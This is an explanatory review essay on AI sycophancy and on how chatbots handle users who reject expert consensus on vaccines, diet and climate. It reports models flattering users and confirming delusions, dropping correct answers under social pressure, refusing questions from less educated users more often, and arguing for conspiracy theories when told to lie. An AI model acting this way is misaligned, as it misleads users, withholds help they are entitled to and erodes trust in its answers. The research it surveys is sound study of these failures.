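An assistant can give in to a user without saying that the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, give the example of a user who has read that vaccines cause autism and asks how. In the bad reply, the assistant mentions various theories, calls the science complex and still debated, and asks which aspect interests her. This accepts her premise and treats a settled question as open, even though the assistant never says that vaccines cause autism. In the good reply, the assistant says that scientists strongly reject the link and offers to explain why the claim doesn't hold up.

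The researchers count the first reply as implicit agreement. The same hedging would be accurate if the user had claimed that people work better from home, because the evidence on that is mixed. They therefore label the user's claim first, then rate the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flag it if the model failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

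Researchers tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages written to invite agreement. The share of replies flagged for open agreement or hedging ranged from 0.18% for the best model to 47.88% for the worst. Because these figures combine the two, they don't show how much of the problem is hedging.

Models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who wanted validation or treated the matter as closed, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who invited criticism. People who reject expert consensus are probably more often in the first group.

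### Which claims models hold on to

Many of the questions in the physician test covered topics few people have strong views on. The models gave in most often on how common a disease is and who is at risk of it, at 16.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% on general descriptions of a disease. A model has probably read a given prevalence figure only a few times, but it has read thousands of refutations of the claim that vaccines cause autism.

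*Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) tested whether models defend some claims better than others. Four models rated 12 health statements on a seven-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. Some statements were clearly false, some exaggerated a real effect, and some were reasonable but worded too absolutely. Each model then saw a counterclaim whose source and evidence each varied on a four-point scale. The sources ranged from an anonymous Reddit user (1) to the World Health Organization (4), and the evidence ranged from a small pilot study (1) to a multi-site randomised trial (4).

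The measure divides the shift in the model's rating by the product of the source's level and the evidence's level, so the same shift scores higher when the source and evidence are weaker. A model that moves two points because a Reddit user cites a pilot study scores 2/(1 × 1) = 2. If it moves two points because the WHO reports a large trial, it scores 2/(4 × 4) = 0.125.

On the clearly false statements, the average scores were 0.02 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.11 for GPT-4o, 0.17 for Grok-3 and 0.26 for Llama-3.3-70B. All four models moved more on the exaggerated and absolute statements, and three of them moved most on the absolute ones. Qi and Lerman describe the scores on false statements as near zero, but that fits Llama less well, since it scored only slightly higher, 0.32, on exaggerated statements.

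They also looked for signs of this in the two open-weight models' internal uncertainty. The correlations were real but weak (0.18 and 0.19), so uncertainty accounted for less than 4% of the variation.

Twelve statements are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that the man with high cholesterol could get an assistant to change its position more easily than the parent could. Sometimes the assistant should change its position, for example if it has told him that everyone must avoid butter and he objects. The score can't distinguish this from gullibility, because a model that moves towards a more accurate view gets the same score as one that moves away from it.

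### When a change of mind helps

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, separated good changes of answer from bad ones. They gave five models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to settle it. After the model answered, they told it that another AI assistant disagreed, without giving any reasons. In some trials this assistant was anonymous, and in others it was a specialist in the field.

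Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. If it abandons 5% of its correct answers under pressure, it loses 45. To make up for that, it has to fix 45 of its 100 wrong answers, or 45%, which is nine times the rate at which it gives up correct ones. In general, if a is the share of first answers that are correct, changing answers raises accuracy only when

(rate of changing wrong answers) / (rate of changing right answers) > a / (1 − a)

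All five models changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but their accuracy still fell by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points when a supposed specialist disagreed with them. GPT-4o-mini changed 16.9% of its correct answers when the specialist disagreed and 10.0% when an anonymous assistant did.

The researchers also ran four newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra, on 250 questions. Only Claude Opus 4.8 passed the threshold. When the anonymous and specialist assistants gave the same short argument, the specialist label raised the share of changed answers by about 2 points for the four models combined, compared with 4.4 to 5.6 points for three older commercial models.

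An assistant that searches the web can encounter this kind of disagreement even if the user says nothing. If it has told the parent that vaccines don't cause autism and then opens the CDC's revised page, it finds an argument against its answer under an expert's name. In a less tightly controlled part of the study, adding an argument to the specialist's disagreement raised the share of changed answers by 12.7 to 35.6 percentage points.

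### Real conversations with Claude

All these experiments use invented users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, studied 1.5 million real conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, the team had Claude models read the conversations, rate them and summarise groups of similar ones.

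One of the researchers' ratings measures the risk that a conversation distorts the user's view of reality. Failing to correct a wrong statistic counts as mild, and backing up a questionable belief counts as moderate. A case counts as severe only if Claude confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information. Severe cases accounted for 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 severe cases.

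In the 7,200 moderate and severe cases examined more closely, Claude had rarely invented anything and had most often agreed too readily with what the user already thought. In the severe cases described, it told users that they really were under surveillance or were prophets. Users usually asked for this confirmation and then built on it, and most of these conversations got worse as they went on.

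The figure of one in 1,300 is a share of all conversations, about 40% of which were about software, and not just of those in which someone stated a false belief. If one conversation in 100 contained a serious false belief, the same figure would mean that Claude confirmed up to about one in 13 of them. Nobody knows the real share. The study doesn't report separately on beliefs about vaccines, diet or climate, but it found that about 5% of conversations on health and wellness had a moderate or severe problem of some kind, including users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

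The method has other weaknesses. Claude models did the rating, and although more than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, one level can separate moderate from severe. A first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. An outside team might have designed the categories differently, but it couldn't have read the conversations, and Anthropic did publish an unflattering result about itself. Other companies' assistants may do better or worse.

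### How chatbots answer questions that invite misinformation

Health researchers have mostly tested a simpler situation, in which the user asks a leading question and never argues. In February 2025, Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten questions on each of five subjects, collecting 250 answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) reports that they published the results in BMJ Open in April 2026.

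Two experts on each subject rated the chatbots' answers and found 49.6% problematic (30% somewhat and 19.6% highly), according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The chatbots did best on vaccines (a standardised score of −2.57, where lower is better) and worst on nutrition (+4.35), which fits the idea that assistants are most accurate where experts agree most. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers.

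The researchers wrote questions that would push the chatbots towards bad advice, so the figure of 49.6% doesn't mean that half of all health answers are poor. The figure also describes chatbots from early 2025, and the companies have since replaced those models, some several times. People still quote it as though it described current assistants.

A smaller study from the same month had more favourable results. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* (Laily, 2026) adapted questions from a scale that measures belief in vaccine conspiracies, such as whether companies cover up the dangers. In eight conversations, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and a medical chatbot called Docus were always neutral or in favour of the vaccine, and the study found no made-up facts. The simulated users asked their list of questions and didn't argue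 with the answers.

The best evidence on newer models comes from the experiments on agreement, and it suggests that these models vary widely. In the Meta tests, some models almost never wrongly agreed, while others did so nearly half the time. A general claim about what "AI chatbots" do when users reject expert consensus is therefore likely to be wrong about several of them.

### Who the user says they are

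Many assistants now remember facts about their users and read them before each reply. To test the effect, Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the invented user just before the message. Wrongful agreement rose in all 14 models, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message.

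The effect shrank when other text came between the profile and the message. When that text was a long conversation about maths, science and coding, agreement was only 2.42 points higher than with no profile. The invented users also stated their preferences more clearly than real people do, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller.

These profiles combined many traits, and none of the 2026 studies varied only a user's politics. Perez and colleagues came close to this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2023). Their invented users introduced themselves as liberal or conservative, then asked about political questions. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would prefer. But those were research models from 2022, and the questions were mostly about opinions. It remains unclear whether a current assistant would give the climate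 user different facts if she mentioned how she votes.

Some evidence suggests that assistants' answers vary with the user's education and nationality. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models factual questions along with a short biography of the person asking. The models were less accurate for users with less education or weaker English. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

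### Lecturing and refusing

Some of those refusals were also condescending, the opposite fault from flattery. An assistant that lectures the parent or refuses to discuss vaccines with her fails her too.

AI assistants rarely seem to refuse health questions outright. In the BMJ Open audit, the chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions, one about anabolic steroids and one about alternative cancer treatments. Both refusals came from Meta AI. The chatbots' usual fault was giving bad answers confidently and with few caveats.

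Researchers have measured lecturing much less than agreement, and their measures of agreement can reward lecturing. In the physician test, the user who pushed back was always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would have scored perfectly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise that a model can wrongly challenge a valid claim, but their main score doesn't count this, so an assistant that disputed every claim would score very well.

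Tang and Lin avoid this problem by counting corrected mistakes as well as abandoned answers. A model that never changes its answer still gets a respectable result under their threshold, since it loses no accuracy. But it also fixes none of its mistakes, even when a user notices one.

### How training on approval teaches agreement

Training an assistant on people's choices between answers can teach it to agree with its users, if people tend to choose answers that agree with them. Developers often train a second model, called a reward or preference model, to predict those choices, and then train the assistant to score well with it. The assistant can learn to agree without any concept of flattery, because answers that agree with the user only need to score slightly higher on average over many rounds of training.

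The ratings do favor agreeable answers, but less than this account suggests. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred answers with rejected ones, the two were most often equally agreeable. In one of the three collections, the preferred answer was more agreeable 35.5% of the time and less agreeable 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points.

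The averages obscure a problem with mistaken moral claims and misjudgments of other people. For these, the gap in favor of agreeable answers was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the answer they like. In Community Alignment, a collection designed to capture diverse values, the gap was −2.3, so raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. How developers collect ratings therefore seems to strongly affect whether the ratings favor agreement.

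Thumbs-up ratings may be a worse guide. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting their beliefs, even when they had visibly adopted a false belief. After OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025, it said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

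Automated graders can cause the same problem. The Meta researchers asked a Claude model to write grading rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning agreement. One rule rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on 20 pairs of rules, each with one rule promoting a quality and one promoting its opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to show the qualities wrongly agreed 0.34 percentage points more often than those trained to show the opposites. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 2.95 points (39.88% compared with 36.93%).

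The effect is modest, and the researchers had picked qualities they expected to cause it. When they picked 20 qualities at random instead, some increased agreement and some reduced it. The experiment shows that a developer can teach flattery by accident, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

Anthropic's preference model seems to neither reward nor penalize flattery much. Sharma and colleagues had Claude write up to 32 replies to each of 360 difficult messages and had the preference model pick the best. Choosing from more replies made the selected ones neither much more nor much less flattering.

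### What reduces it

Some of the simplest remedies are instructions. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave five models illogical requests, such as to write a note telling people to take acetaminophen because Tylenol, which is the same drug, has new side effects. The models complied up to 100% of the time, although they could match the drug names correctly. They refused much more often when instructed that they could refuse and should recall the facts first. Further training on examples of illogical requests also helped, without lowering their scores on general tests.

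Tang and Lin tested an instruction telling an assistant to change its answer only on the basis of evidence. The instruction reduced harmful changes from 171 to 76 when a second assistant gave only its answer. It helped less when the second assistant also gave an argument, and users who reject expert consensus usually have arguments too.

Giving the model the correct answer works well against false premises but poorly against contradiction, as the physician test showed. A developer could also leave out the user's profile when the question is factual. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest something like this. In their experiment, the 14 models wrongly agreed about 7 points less often without the profile, which gives an idea of the benefit.

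*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares two ways a model can give in to a user. In one, the model corrects a false claim and then accepts it when the user insists. In the other, it stays neutral on a matter of opinion and then takes the user's side. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect the first kind from the model's internal activity, then tested it on the second. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma-3-12B but only 0.61 on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that Llama handles the two quite differently.

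They then "steered" Llama by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity as it wrote. A single pattern for both kinds cut the rate of giving in to 11% on facts and 14% on opinions before too many replies could no longer be classed as either giving in or holding firm. Separate patterns cut it to 9% and 7%.

Both models are small, and a company would need to repeat the work on its own models. But the result matters for the man with high cholesterol, who might press the assistant on whether saturated fat raises LDL or on whether butter is worth the risk. A developer who has trained an assistant to hold firm on one question can't assume it will hold firm on the other. Arguably, the assistant should also let the man decide for himself whether to eat butter.

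Developers should also test these remedies on cases where the user is right. If the man points out that the assistant mixed up the 10% and 6% limits on saturated fat, the assistant should check, agree with him and fix the meal plan.

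## What contradiction does to users' beliefs and trust

Suppose the assistant holds firm and politely tells the parent that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism. She might believe it, ignore it, or take her next question to an assistant that agrees with her. If contradiction mostly drives people away, an accurate answer does less good than it seems to.

### Telling people that experts agree

The quickest way to contradict the parent is to say that nearly all experts think she is wrong. In *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022), van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 experiments that tested such messages about climate change, genetically engineered food and vaccines. The messages raised people's estimates of how much scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but raised belief in the scientific claims by only 0.12. Someone who started in the middle of the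 group would move past about 21% of the others with the first change and about 5% with the second. Few of the experiments concerned vaccines, so the averages mostly describe the other two subjects.

Većkalov and colleagues (2024) found much the same in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, which had 10,527 participants. Reading that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate raised people's estimates of that agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. Their own beliefs about climate change moved by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, and the message didn't directly increase their support for public action. It worked better on people who had underestimated the agreement, including people on the political right and people who distrusted climate scientists.

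People can learn what scientists think without believing it themselves, and this needn't be irrational. A parent who distrusts vaccine researchers needs either a reason to trust them or the evidence they relied on.

Telling people about a scientific consensus may not change their beliefs. In one experiment from *Gender and ideological orientation moderate the influence of climate misinformation*, people who read about the consensus on climate change ended up about as sceptical of it (an average score of 2.73) as people who read about volcanic ash (2.66). People who read a text denying climate change scored 2.96. However, the experiment was small, and the gap between the consensus and denial groups could be due to chance.

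Stating the consensus partly protects readers from the false impression created by balanced coverage, but it is unlikely to change a firm believer's mind.

### What became of the backfire effect

For several years, many people thought that correcting a false belief could strengthen it. In *When Corrections Fail* (2010), Nyhan and Reifler had people read a news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. In one experiment, conservatives who also read a correction became more likely to believe that the weapons existed. The researchers called this a backfire effect. A developer who thought it was common might have concluded that an assistant should never contradict anyone about politics.

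In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Wood and Porter tested corrections on 52 political issues with more than 10,100 people and found none that reliably backfired. *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information* found a similar result among climate sceptics, who read either one of 60 newspaper articles about climate change or an unrelated article. Across 935 responses, the sceptics who read about climate change moved slightly towards the scientific view on average. An index of their attitudes rose by 0.07 standard deviations, mostly because they came to see climate change as more urgent.

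The vaccine evidence is a bit more worrying. *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan et al., 2014) tested several messages on 1,759 parents. Correcting the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism made parents less likely to believe it. But among the parents with the least favourable views of vaccines, the correction also lowered their stated intention to vaccinate a future child. These parents may have accepted the correction and then thought of other objections. Haglin tried to reproduce a similar result for the flu vaccine in *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017), but couldn't.

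Backfire now looks rare, and Nyhan himself argued in 2021 that it doesn't explain why false beliefs last. He thinks it matters more that corrections wear off while people keep hearing the false claim from politicians and others they trust. One honest answer from an assistant is therefore unlikely to harden the parent's view, and the greater risk is that she'll have drifted back to it by the next appointment.

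### Arguing with believers

An assistant can do more than report how many experts agree. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, such as that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. Each person described the theory and their evidence for it in their own words, then exchanged messages for about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to rebut that evidence. A control group talked with it about a neutral topic.

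On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers contacted people from the first experiment again after ten days and two months and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. Belief fell less, by about 6 points, among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world.

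These effects are much larger than those of consensus messages, but they are still partial. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who argued with the model ended below the midpoint of the scale, so nearly three-quarters still thought the theory at least as likely as not. In the Science News article *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, Robbie Sutton, a psychologist who studies conspiracy theories, said that the longings that draw people to such theories remain.

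### Which part of the conversation works

The conversations could have worked because the model was patient, fluent or well informed, or because people thought it was neutral. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these features one at a time in *Just the Facts*. Their second experiment used a newer model than the first, so the table's figures are best compared within each experiment.

| Experiment | What participants received | Average fall in belief (points) |
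|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | Model told to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Participants told that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Model told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Full conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message | 11.8 |
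| 2 | Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Only removing the evidence and reasoning made a clear difference. People who talked to the model without them still read that their theory was false, but then got stories or requests to think about, say, the victims of 9/11. Building rapport had no detectable association with how much people's beliefs changed. Citing credible sources and expert agreement did have one, though the researchers didn't vary this separately. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so warmth or brevity might still matter somewhat.

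OpenAI's rules discourage the assistant from trying to persuade users who haven't asked for it. If giving users only the relevant facts changes about as many minds as trying to persuade them, as the result for informing suggests, the assistant loses little by following those rules.

The result for a single message supports warning the man with high cholesterol once instead of on every recipe. By the earlier calculation, one clear statement was worth making if it changed about 6% of plans. In the second experiment, 16.8% of people who began above the midpoint ended below it after one message, compared with 1.5% of the control group, so about 15% crossed because of the message. But the man may be less likely to change his plans, because he would have to give up butter, whereas people can stop believing a conspiracy theory without changing their habits.

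A user who rejects expert consensus might also distrust the assistant. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that people with low trust in AI still changed their beliefs by about 10.7 points, somewhat less than others. They also cite a study in which people who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their beliefs about as much as people who knew it was an AI. In the 2024 experiments, people who distrusted institutions, as many parents who reject vaccines probably do, also tended to change their beliefs less.

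### A chatbot against a web page

A trial on the HPV vaccine had less favorable results. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues published it in JAMA Network Open on 8 June 2026, according to Penn LDI's *How the U.S. Can Regulate AI Without Stifling Health Care Innovation*. They recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom whose children were eligible for the vaccine but hadn't had it, or whose vaccination status was unknown. On average, the parents rated their chance of vaccinating within a year at 27 on a scale from 0 to 100.

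Some parents read nothing. Others spent at least three minutes reading their own government's information about the vaccine, which was about 600 words long. The rest spent at least three minutes talking with GPT-4o, which had been given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. One version of the chatbot used the model's usual style, and the other was more conversational and kept each message to three sentences.

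ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026) gives the results in standard deviations, compared with parents who read nothing:

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government information | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | 0.48 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Chatbot, conversational style | 0.33 | 0.11 | no clear effect |

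The government information raised intentions by 13.5 points at first and 5.9 points after 45 days. The usual chatbot initially raised them by about as much as the government information did, and the conversational one by about 5 points less. None of the three increased the number of parents who reported vaccinating their child in the next 45 days, or the number who clicked a link to schedule an appointment.

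In Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools*, senior researcher Sharath Chandra Guntuku says, "Comparing a chatbot to nothing isn't really a fair test." Most of the trials in which chatbots looked persuasive made that comparison. How a chatbot compares with existing material may also depend on the subject. Health agencies have spent years learning what worries parents about the HPV vaccine, so a good page already answers most of their concerns. No agency has written a page that addresses everyone who thinks the moon landing was fake, so a tailored reply has more to add.

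Another trial did find a change in behaviour. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a chatbot offered to parents of middle-school girls in China. About 7% of the girls whose parents had the chatbot got the vaccine or an appointment for it within two weeks, compared with about 2% of the other girls. But the control group got nothing in place of the chatbot, and many of the parents may have lacked information rather than rejected the vaccine.

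So when the parent asks about a vaccine, the assistant could give her a good public-health page and offer to answer any questions it doesn't cover.

### Smaller effects on climate sceptics

Climate sceptics seem to change their views less than conspiracy believers do. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports two experiments with ChatGPT, with 949 and 333 participants. In the first, short conversations made sceptics a little less confident in their views and a little more willing to act. The second also found a modest fall in scepticism, but the effect wasn't consistent across the two experiments.

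In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, participants first named their main reservation about climate change, and a model then tried to address it. The most common reservation was that the causes are natural (15%). Others felt overwhelmed by the problem (10%) or worried about what climate policies would cost (8%). *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) cites earlier studies in which conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's specific reservations and their general scepticism about climate change.

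That mixture of reservations may explain part of the difference. The satellite measurements of the sun are direct evidence on whether the warming is natural. No measurement can settle how much a country should pay to limit it, so a user who has lost the argument about causes may still hold her view because of the costs.

### Assistants that argue for the false claim

If facts change minds, assistants might be better at correcting people than at misleading them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The study randomly assigned them to a model that argued against the theory or one that argued for it, with permission to lie.

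In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results. However, 16% of people changed their belief by 40 points or more when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

People apparently respond to what looks like evidence, and during a conversation they can't easily tell whether it's real. So a developer can't judge an assistant's answers by how many minds they change. If a supplement company tells its chatbot to raise doubts about vaccines, the chatbot may be as persuasive as one that tells the truth.

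Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left its arguments against the theories about as effective as before. The model sometimes ended up arguing against a theory because it couldn't find honest arguments in favour. When it did argue in favour, it could still mislead people by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context.

Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions and raised belief by 16 to 23 points, while GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued the other side, and belief fell by 14 points. In all the experiments, a second conversation that corrected the false claims undid the damage, but the correction came immediately afterwards, which seldom happens outside an experiment.

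### Whether contradicted users stay

In the first of these experiments, people described the model that supported their theory as more collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought it gave them more new information and stronger arguments. Yet trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale for those who heard support and 0.37 for those who heard objections. In a pooled analysis of all four experiments, however, Costello and colleagues report slightly better ratings for the model that argued against the theory. They don't explain the conflict, but the differences are small in both analyses.

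Users may learn from an assistant that contradicts them even if they dislike the conversation. The Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes an older study in which climate sceptics were disappointed with a GPT-3 chatbot but ended up more supportive of the scientific consensus. A developer who looked only at satisfaction scores would have counted those conversations as failures.

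*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics such as gun control with a chatbot that either agreed with them or challenged them. Participants preferred the agreeable chatbot and chose to use it more often. They thought it was unbiased and the challenging one was highly biased. Agreement made people more extreme and more certain, while being challenged made them less so.

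In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found something similar for personal conflicts. People who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again.

It is harder to say how many people would switch assistants over a disagreement about vaccines. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought the older model back for paying customers within days. But those users mostly missed GPT-4o's warmth, and an assistant can be warm while disagreeing. Most people use an assistant for many things, and the man with high cholesterol might put up with a paragraph about LDL because the assistant also does his spreadsheets.

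The assistant's wording may help. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics engagement with climate science*, a language model reworded climate headlines to fit sceptics' perspectives without changing the facts. Among 2,000 people using a mock social media site, the new headlines drew more bookmarks and upvotes, especially from the most sceptical. So an assistant could begin its answer to the climate user with what she gets right.

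### How ordinary use differs

Most participants in these trials were online volunteers who had agreed to finish a study, but a user at home can close the window after the first sentence she dislikes. There are small signs of this even in the trials. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 5.1% of people dropped out after starting a full conversation about their theory, compared with 2.4% in a conversation about something else and 0.8% of those who got a single message. Only 26 people dropped out altogether, so the differences may not mean much. Fewer parents also finished the chatbot versions of the HPV trial.

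The models' task was also unusual, because researchers told most of them to change one belief and gave them the person's reasons in advance. The man with high cholesterol wants a meal plan, and may mention only in passing that he thinks saturated fat is harmless. He hasn't set aside eight minutes to discuss it, and might resent a model that tried to discuss it for that long.

*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* used a more natural setting, in which 1,201 people began the conversation themselves to learn what they could do about climate change. Afterward, they had fewer misconceptions and stronger intentions to act. But they were already concerned about the climate, so the result provides little evidence about people who reject the consensus.

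Almost all of the trials measured beliefs or intentions, usually within minutes, and the HPV trial shows why that matters. A 13-point rise in the parent's intention to vaccinate protects her child from measles only if she later takes the child to the clinic.

### One persuader for millions of people

Some people worry that if contradiction does change users' beliefs, it could make opinion more uniform than is healthy. A handful of companies make the assistants that hundreds of millions of people use, and those assistants might all push towards the same answers.

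In the Annenberg survey, 13% of US adults thought that childhood vaccines cause autism. If each of them had one full conversation with an assistant, and 23% changed sides as in the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, 10% of adults would still believe it. But people have many conversations over the years, and they ask about subjects on which the assistant may be wrong or the experts undecided.

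*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) uses the history of stomach ulcers to explain how this could harm research. Some doctors suspected that bacteria caused ulcers long before Marshall and Warren did. In 1954, a study of more than 1,000 patients failed to find any bacteria in the stomach, and most researchers gave up on the idea. In Zollman's computer models, scientists who see all of each other's results agree sooner but are more likely to agree on the wrong answer, because one misleading study can persuade everyone at once. Scientists who hear from only a few colleagues take longer to agree, and some keep testing the unpopular idea.

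If every researcher consulted the same assistant, it could have the same effect as that 1954 study. This is a good reason for the assistant to tell a gastroenterologist which rival explanations nobody has properly tested. It's a much weaker reason to leave the parent's belief alone, since she isn't running a study and her child could catch measles in the meantime. An assistant that agreed with everyone wouldn't preserve useful disagreement either. In the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, agreement made people more certain of what they already thought, which gives them less reason to test it.

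Users can also protect themselves to some extent. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short general warning helped people resist a model that was trying to change their views. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the model would try to persuade them made no clear difference, perhaps because the model had good evidence. Ideally, a warning would make people resist bad arguments more than good ones. Researchers could test that by giving the same warning before true and false claims.

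It would help to know whether assistants move people in the direction they would have gone with more information and time. *DeliberationBench* (2026) offers a way to check, based on deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens give their opinions on a policy before and after reading balanced material and discussing it with each other and with experts. The benchmark has people discuss the same proposals with different AI models and compares the changes in their views with those of the poll participants. An assistant could pass this test and still make opinion more uniform, since people who deliberate sometimes end up agreeing. If an assistant moved people in a direction that deliberation doesn't, its developer would have to explain why.
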